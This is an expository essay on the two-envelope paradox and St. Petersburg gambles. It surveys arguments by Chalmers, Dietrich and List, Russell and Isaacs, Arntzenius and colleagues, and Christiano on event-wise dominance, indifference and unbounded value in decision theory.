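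The fees average 5/24, or about 21p a round. If the weak law of large numbers applied, and the average gain before fees settled down near zero, the fees would almost certainly decide the result in the end. But in Black's example the chance of winning or losing more than t pounds in a round shrinks only in proportion to 1/t, which is too slow for the weak law. A few huge swaps dominate the total however long you play. In a million rounds you would pay about £208,000 in fees, while in more than half of all such runs the swaps themselves would win or lose you over £2 million. The chance of losing overall settles at about 52 or 53 per cent and doesn't approach certainty. At least one of the two players must lose, as Clark and Shackel say, but they also say that it becomes ever more likely that both do, and that chance stays near 5 per cent. (All these figures are derived here.)

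An upper limit doesn't make the calculation much more useful. If the smaller amount can't exceed £2^40, about a trillion pounds, swapping has an expected gain of exactly zero, and the fees must eventually exceed any gains from swapping. But in a million rounds you have only about one chance in a million of getting the largest pair, so your results would look just like those of the unlimited game. Gill (2020) makes the general point in *Anna Karenina and The Two Envelopes Problem* that if you cut off such a distribution far enough out, expected value remains a poor guide to decisions, although everything is finite.

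A better policy for someone who can look is to swap on finding £8 or less and keep anything larger. You then collect the gain when you hold £8 against £16, and avoid the matching loss when you hold £16 against £8. Before fees, this earns £25/48, or 52p, a round more than never swapping, and after Clark and Shackel's fees it still earns 33p. No swap can win or lose more than £8, so the law of large numbers applies here and a long run will almost certainly show the profit. Clark and Shackel objected to grouping by your own envelope because each partial sum describes a game in which a gain has lost its matching loss. That objection has force when the envelopes are sealed, but someone who looks inside can play exactly that game.

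So Meacham and Weisberg are right that looking can make swapping worthwhile. Citing an argument of Chalmers's, they add that you can consistently believe this and still see no benefit in swapping sealed envelopes. But holding both views can lose you money. In *Infinite Prospects*, Russell and Isaacs (2020) describe a woman who spends $50 on a journey to exchange her St. Petersburg ticket for another with $100 added. When she arrives, she learns what the second ticket paid and decides to keep her original, so the $50 is wasted.

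The same thing can happen with Black's envelopes. Someone offers to open the other envelope in front of you for 5p, and then to let you swap yours for it plus 10p. While both are sealed you regard them as equally good, so this looks like a profit of 5p, and you pay. But whatever amount you see in the other envelope, you will expect yours to hold at least 28p more, so you refuse the swap and keep your original envelope, having lost 5p. Clark and Shackel's peeker, who stays indifferent and takes the 10p, would usually avoid this loss but would also give up the 52p a round. Meacham and Weisberg could reply that decision theory doesn't rank the sealed envelopes and so doesn't recommend paying the 5p, but then it doesn't recommend being indifferent between them either.

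## Chalmers's diagnosis and the price of unbounded value

Meacham and Weisberg borrowed from Chalmers the claim that you can want to swap no matter what amount you find in your envelope, yet see no reason to swap before opening it. Chalmers defended this claim with a simpler game than Broome's or Black's. Each envelope holds the prize from an independent St. Petersburg gamble, which pays £2^n if a fair coin first lands heads on toss n.

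Suppose you open your envelope and find £16. The other envelope has a 7/8 chance of holding less and only a 1/16 chance of holding more. But its amount was set by a different coin, so its expected value is still infinite, and if you go by expected value you will swap, as you would with any other amount. (A finite expected value can be enough. If the other envelope paid out only when heads came within the first 17 tosses, it would still be worth £17 on average.) Yet while both envelopes are sealed, you have no reason to prefer either one.

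### Why dominance fails

The step from "I would swap whatever I found" to "I should swap now" relies on event-wise dominance, the principle that if you prefer an option given each event in a partition, you should prefer it overall. A partition is a list of possibilities of which exactly one is true, such as the amounts your envelope might hold. Chalmers concludes that the principle is false. So is its counterpart in probability theory, that a quantity with a positive expected value given every event must have a positive expected value overall.

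Chalmers traces the failure to the gains and losses from swapping, which each add up to infinity. A series like that has no sum, but you can always group its terms so that every group is positive, or so that every group is negative. For Black's distribution, grouping by the amount in your own envelope makes every group positive, and grouping by the amount in the other makes every group negative.

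This account covers more cases than Clark and Shackel's classification. In one of their examples the leftover gain is 1/(n+1), and they count it as free of paradox because grouping by either envelope gives zero. Apart from the outcomes with £1 and £2, which cancel, the gains are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and the losses are the same size. Now bundle each loss with two gains:

(1/2 + 1/3 − 1/2), (1/4 + 1/5 − 1/3), (1/6 + 1/7 − 1/4), …

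The expected gain from swapping is positive in every bundle, so if someone looked in both envelopes and told you only which bundle the outcome belonged to, you would want to swap whatever they said. With the opposite bundles, you would always want to keep your envelope. The same construction works whenever the average amount in the envelopes is infinite, so event-wise dominance fails in all those cases, including the ones where the obvious groupings agree.

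Chalmers's diagnosis of the original paradox depends on whether the average amount is finite. If it is, there are some amounts on which you don't expect to gain by swapping, and anyone who thinks you gain on all of them has ignored the probability distribution. If the average is infinite, you may expect to gain on every amount, but it doesn't follow that you should swap a sealed envelope. Chalmers thinks dominance reasoning may be safe when all the expected values are finite and the series converge absolutely, and he leaves open how much more widely it applies. Ackermans doubts that the dominance principle is valid at all. But for someone who maximizes expected value, it has to hold whenever the expected gain is finite, because that gain is then an average of the gains given each event.

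Chalmers offered this to correct his earlier treatment. In his 1994 paper, he gave a distribution for which the other envelope is worth about 1.12 times any amount you find, unless that amount is near the minimum, when it is worth double. Because both envelopes had an infinite average value, he called this "merely counterintuitive". He later decided that this answer dealt with the numbers but not the decision, because someone holding a sealed envelope still had an apparently good argument for swapping it, and he hadn't identified the bad step.

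### Indifference without averages

Rejecting an argument for swapping doesn't give you a reason to be indifferent. Dietrich and List give one that doesn't involve averaging payoffs. Their indifference principle is that if two gambles give the same probability to every payoff, you should be indifferent between them. In Broome's game, each envelope has a 5/27 probability of holding £4, and the probabilities also match for every other amount, so you should be indifferent before opening one. They base this principle on a more general one, that only the probabilities of the payoffs should matter to your preferences.

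For the decision after opening, Dietrich and List add that you should maximize expected value when the expected values are finite. If you find £4, the other envelope has an expected value of £4.40, so you should swap. Their two principles apply to different situations, so they can't conflict unless you connect those situations by event-wise dominance. Dietrich and List reject event-wise dominance, and point out that combining it with finite expectation maximization implies that you should prefer swapping to keeping and also keeping to swapping.

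Dietrich and List think you can keep state-wise dominance, which applies only when an option is better in every fully described state of the world. The event "you hold £2" contains two such states, one in which the other envelope holds £1 and one in which it holds £4. You prefer swapping given the event, but not given the first state. By contrast, your envelope plus an extra pound is better than your envelope alone in every state. Dietrich and List therefore don't argue for indifference by saying that both envelopes are worth infinity, because that argument would also make you indifferent to the extra pound.

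Dietrich and List describe Meacham and Weisberg as having refuted Clark and Shackel, because nested expectations are only "expected-expected gains" and because the choice of grouping assumes the symmetry it was supposed to establish. The first reason is strong, but the second is less so, because Dietrich and List also start from a symmetry, namely that the two amounts have the same distribution. But they infer indifference from it by a stated principle, without calculating any sums.

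Clark and Shackel advise swapping in their two-stage game. The indifference principle rules this out, so "refuted" is a fair description of that advice. But both pairs of authors reach the same conclusion about the shuffled envelopes.

Dietrich and List also construct a version with no averages and no large sums. Each envelope holds some fraction of a dollar, and every pair of fractions between 0 and 1 is possible. Someone who judges an option by its best possible outcome will swap after seeing any amount, because the other envelope could hold more, while someone who judges by the worst will always keep. Before looking, both are indifferent. Dietrich and List take this to show that the paradox doesn't depend on unbounded payoffs. It still requires infinitely many possible amounts, because with finitely many, an optimist who found the largest would have no reason to swap.

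### Lin's wasted journey

If you give up event-wise dominance, you can lose money for nothing, as with the offer to open Black's second envelope for 5p. Russell and Isaacs think this shows that Chalmers was wrong to blame the principle. They would keep it and reject the preferences that conflict with it.

In their story, Lin, who values every dollar equally, wastes $50 on a journey to exchange St. Petersburg tickets. When she arrives, she learns that the coin for the other ticket first landed heads on the fourth flip, so that ticket is worth $16. With the extra $100, the trade would bring her $116, but she values her own unplayed ticket above any finite sum, so she goes home. Had the first heads come on the thirtieth flip, she would have turned down more than a billion dollars. Since she would have refused whatever the result, the journey was bound to leave her $50 worse off than if she had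 stayed at home.

Russell and Isaacs also have a version in which Lin foresees the exchange. The other ticket holder is coming to meet her, and will tell Lin how her ticket turned out before offering to swap tickets if Lin pays $100. Lin knows that she will accept the offer, whatever she hears. For now, she considers the two tickets equally good and would rather lose $50 than $100, so she pays $50 to prevent the meeting, even though she could have gone to it and kept her ticket for nothing.

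Lin violates what Russell and Isaacs call the Countable Sure Thing Principle. According to this principle, for any partition into events that each have positive probability, if B is at least as good as A given every event, then B is at least as good as A overall, and if B is also better given at least one event, it is better overall. Restricted to finite partitions, this is in effect a principle of Leonard Savage's that most decision theorists accept. They accept it partly because people who violate it choose plans that are sure to do worse than another available plan, pay to avoid information, and ignore the advice of better-informed friends who share their aims. Russell and Isaacs argue that none of these reasons depends on how many events the partition contains.

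Their principle implies that nobody can rationally value the St. Petersburg gamble as Lin does. She prefers an unplayed ticket to any sum a ticket could win, so the principle would require her to prefer an unplayed ticket to another exactly like it.

Lin faces a similar problem even if she accepts only the weaker principle that a tiny chance of a great enough prize can beat any modest certainty. Kosonen's *Expected Value Fanaticism* lists the result that this principle conflicts with two others taken together. The first is stochastic dominance, which says that a gamble is better if it gives you at least as good a chance of reaching every amount and a better chance of reaching some. The second says that if X isn't better than Y given any answer to some question, then X isn't better than Y now. Lin's tickets show the conflict. The other ticket plus $100 is better than hers by stochastic dominance,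 but once she knows what the other ticket paid, that amount plus $100 is never better than her ticket.

### Are the losses irrational?

If a rational person can suffer such losses, Savage's principle loses some of its support. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne argue in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (2003) that a rational person can. They use two tickets with the same structure as Broome's envelopes, except that each pair of amounts is three-quarters as likely as the pair below it. You learn that ticket A is worth, say, $4, and may pay a cent to receive the value of B minus the value of A. Then someone erases your memory of A's value, tells you that B is worth $8, and offers you the value of A minus the value of B for another cent.

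Your expected gain before the fee is 57 cents in the first round and $1.14 in the second, so you pay the fee both times. The two payments you receive cancel out, and you lose two cents. Arntzenius and his co-authors find no fault with your reasoning in either round. You lost because you had no way to bind yourself in advance to refuse. They tell a similar story about two friends who share their winnings and each see one ticket. Both friends pay, although they knew all along that together they would lose.

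They also argue that dominance is unreliable in infinite cases generally. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and tells Eve that she will be expelled from the Garden only if she takes infinitely many of them. For each piece, she does better to take it, whatever else she takes, but if she takes every piece she is expelled.

Russell and Isaacs reply that Eve's situation differs from Lin's. However many pieces Eve takes while staying in the Garden, she could have taken one more, so nobody can blame her for choosing a plan that another plan beats. Lin could have stayed at home, and no other plan available to her was sure to beat that. The excuse about binding does apply to Lin, but it has nothing to do with infinity. Someone who loses money by violating Savage's principle in a finite case could equally say that they were rational at each moment and merely unable to bind themselves.

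This is a good reply to anyone who accepts the finite principle because of the losses it prevents, but it doesn't work against people who think rationality concerns only single choices and would offer the excuse in finite cases too. Meacham (*Binding and Its Consequences*, 2010) argues that the excuse has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory, and that we should reject it.

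Arntzenius and colleagues have a more direct reason for tolerating preferences like Lin's. Suppose Methuselah would give up a sure dollar for any chance of living longer, however small, provided the extra life was long enough. This preference seems coherent, but no scale with an upper limit can represent it. Russell and Isaacs must say that Methuselah is irrational. Their principle forbids an endless sequence of prospects in which each is at least twice as good as the last, but it doesn't rule out all infinite value. You may still regard a trip to the aquarium as infinitely better than a trip to the park, if nothing is better than the aquarium.

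### Equal odds and a free £2

Dietrich and List's indifference principle has its own problem when there are several gambles to trade. Russell and Isaacs mention a 2009 result by Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane that shows this. Let W be the prize from a St. Petersburg gamble, and let one more fair coin toss settle two further gambles, X1 and X2.

| Extra coin | X1 pays | X2 pays | X1 + X2 − 2W |
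|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | £2 | twice W | £2 |
| Tails | twice W | £2 | £2 |

X1 pays £2 with probability 1/2, £4 with probability 1/4 (when the coin lands tails and W is £2), and so on. So X1 has the same distribution as W, and so does X2. By the indifference principle, exchanging W for either one is worth nothing to you. Suppose that the values of such trades add up, so that making both is also worth nothing. But if you hold two tickets that each pay W, and exchange one for X1 and the other for X2, you are £2 better off in every state.

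Since the two trades are alike and together bring £2, it is natural to value each at £1. Looking at W leads to the same value. If W is £8, X1 pays £2 or £16, an average of £9, which is £1 more than W, and the difference is £1 for every other value of W. On this view, two gambles with identical odds can differ in value, and Dietrich and List's principle is false.

The example alone doesn't give you a reason to prefer one envelope to the other, because W and X1 aren't interchangeable, whereas the envelopes are. There is a 1/4 chance that W is £2 and X1 is £4, but only a 1/8 chance that W is £4 and X1 is £2. You might therefore limit indifference to interchangeable pairs, which would fit Clark and Shackel's emphasis on the symmetry of the game.

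This doesn't work for long. Let Z be the prize from a separate St. Petersburg gamble. Z and W are then interchangeable, like Chalmers's envelopes, and so are Z and X1. If you are indifferent within each pair, and indifference carries over from one pair to the next, you must be indifferent between W and X1 after all. The easiest assumption to drop is that if you are indifferent to each of two trades, you are indifferent to making both. Dietrich and List never use it. But then someone who holds X1 and X2, and judges each trade by itself, could exchange both for W and be certain to lose £2. Russell and Isaacs avoid the problem because they rule out the unbounded values it requires.

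### An impossibility result

The computer scientist Paul Christiano has proved that the conflict doesn't depend on envelopes, or on measuring value in numbers. Suppose there is an endless sequence of outcomes, each more than twice as good as the last, such as winning £1, £3, £9, £27 and so on. A gamble could then pay nothing with probability 1/2, £1 with probability 1/4, £3 with probability 1/8, £9 with probability 1/16, and so on.

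Each result of the gamble can be replaced with a better one. A payout of £0 becomes a coin toss for £1, £1 becomes a coin toss for £3, which is worth £1.50 on average, £3 becomes a coin toss for £9, and so on. Since every replacement is better than the original result, the new gamble should be better than the old one. But it pays £1 with probability 1/4, £3 with probability 1/8 and £9 with probability 1/16, exactly as before, so the gamble would have to be better than itself.

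To escape, you can deny that infinitely many improvements always add up to an improvement, or that value is unbounded. You could also refuse to consider any gamble whose average is infinite, which would exclude Broome's and Black's envelopes along with this one. Value could then remain unbounded, as long as large amounts were improbable enough. But you can describe the excluded gambles with only a coin and a list of prizes, and if you gave even a tiny probability to being offered one, your prospects would have an infinite average too.

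Recent work still looks for a way to keep unbounded value. *Decision theory unbound* (2024) re-examines the basic principles that connect probability and value, and argues that unbounded value in ethics is compatible with a desirable decision theory. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) uses hyperreal numbers, which include infinite numbers, such as ω, that obey the ordinary rules of arithmetic. It gives the St. Petersburg gamble the value log₂(ω) and a half chance of the gamble half that value, which is an improvement on calling both infinite. But Russell and Isaacs had already objected to any such value. A guaranteed outcome worth log₂(ω) would be better than every prize the gamble can pay, and so better than the gamble.

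Christiano's result gets worse if outcomes can be arbitrarily bad as well as arbitrarily good. A gamble might have outcomes of +£1, −£2, +£7, −£14, +£31, −£62 and so on, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. If you group each gain with the loss after it, every part of the gamble is worth £0 on average. If you instead leave the £1 by itself and group each loss with the gain after it, every part is worth £1 on average. So you can't even hold that a gamble is at least as good as a certain sum whenever each of its parts is.

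The same manoeuvre works with Black's envelopes. Because their total gains and total losses are both infinite, you can bundle the outcomes so that, given any bundle, swapping is worth more than a £1,000 fee. You can also bundle them differently, so that keeping is worth more than the fee given any bundle. If you are indifferent between the sealed envelopes but would still prefer to have an extra £1,000, you have to give up event-wise dominance even in this weaker form.
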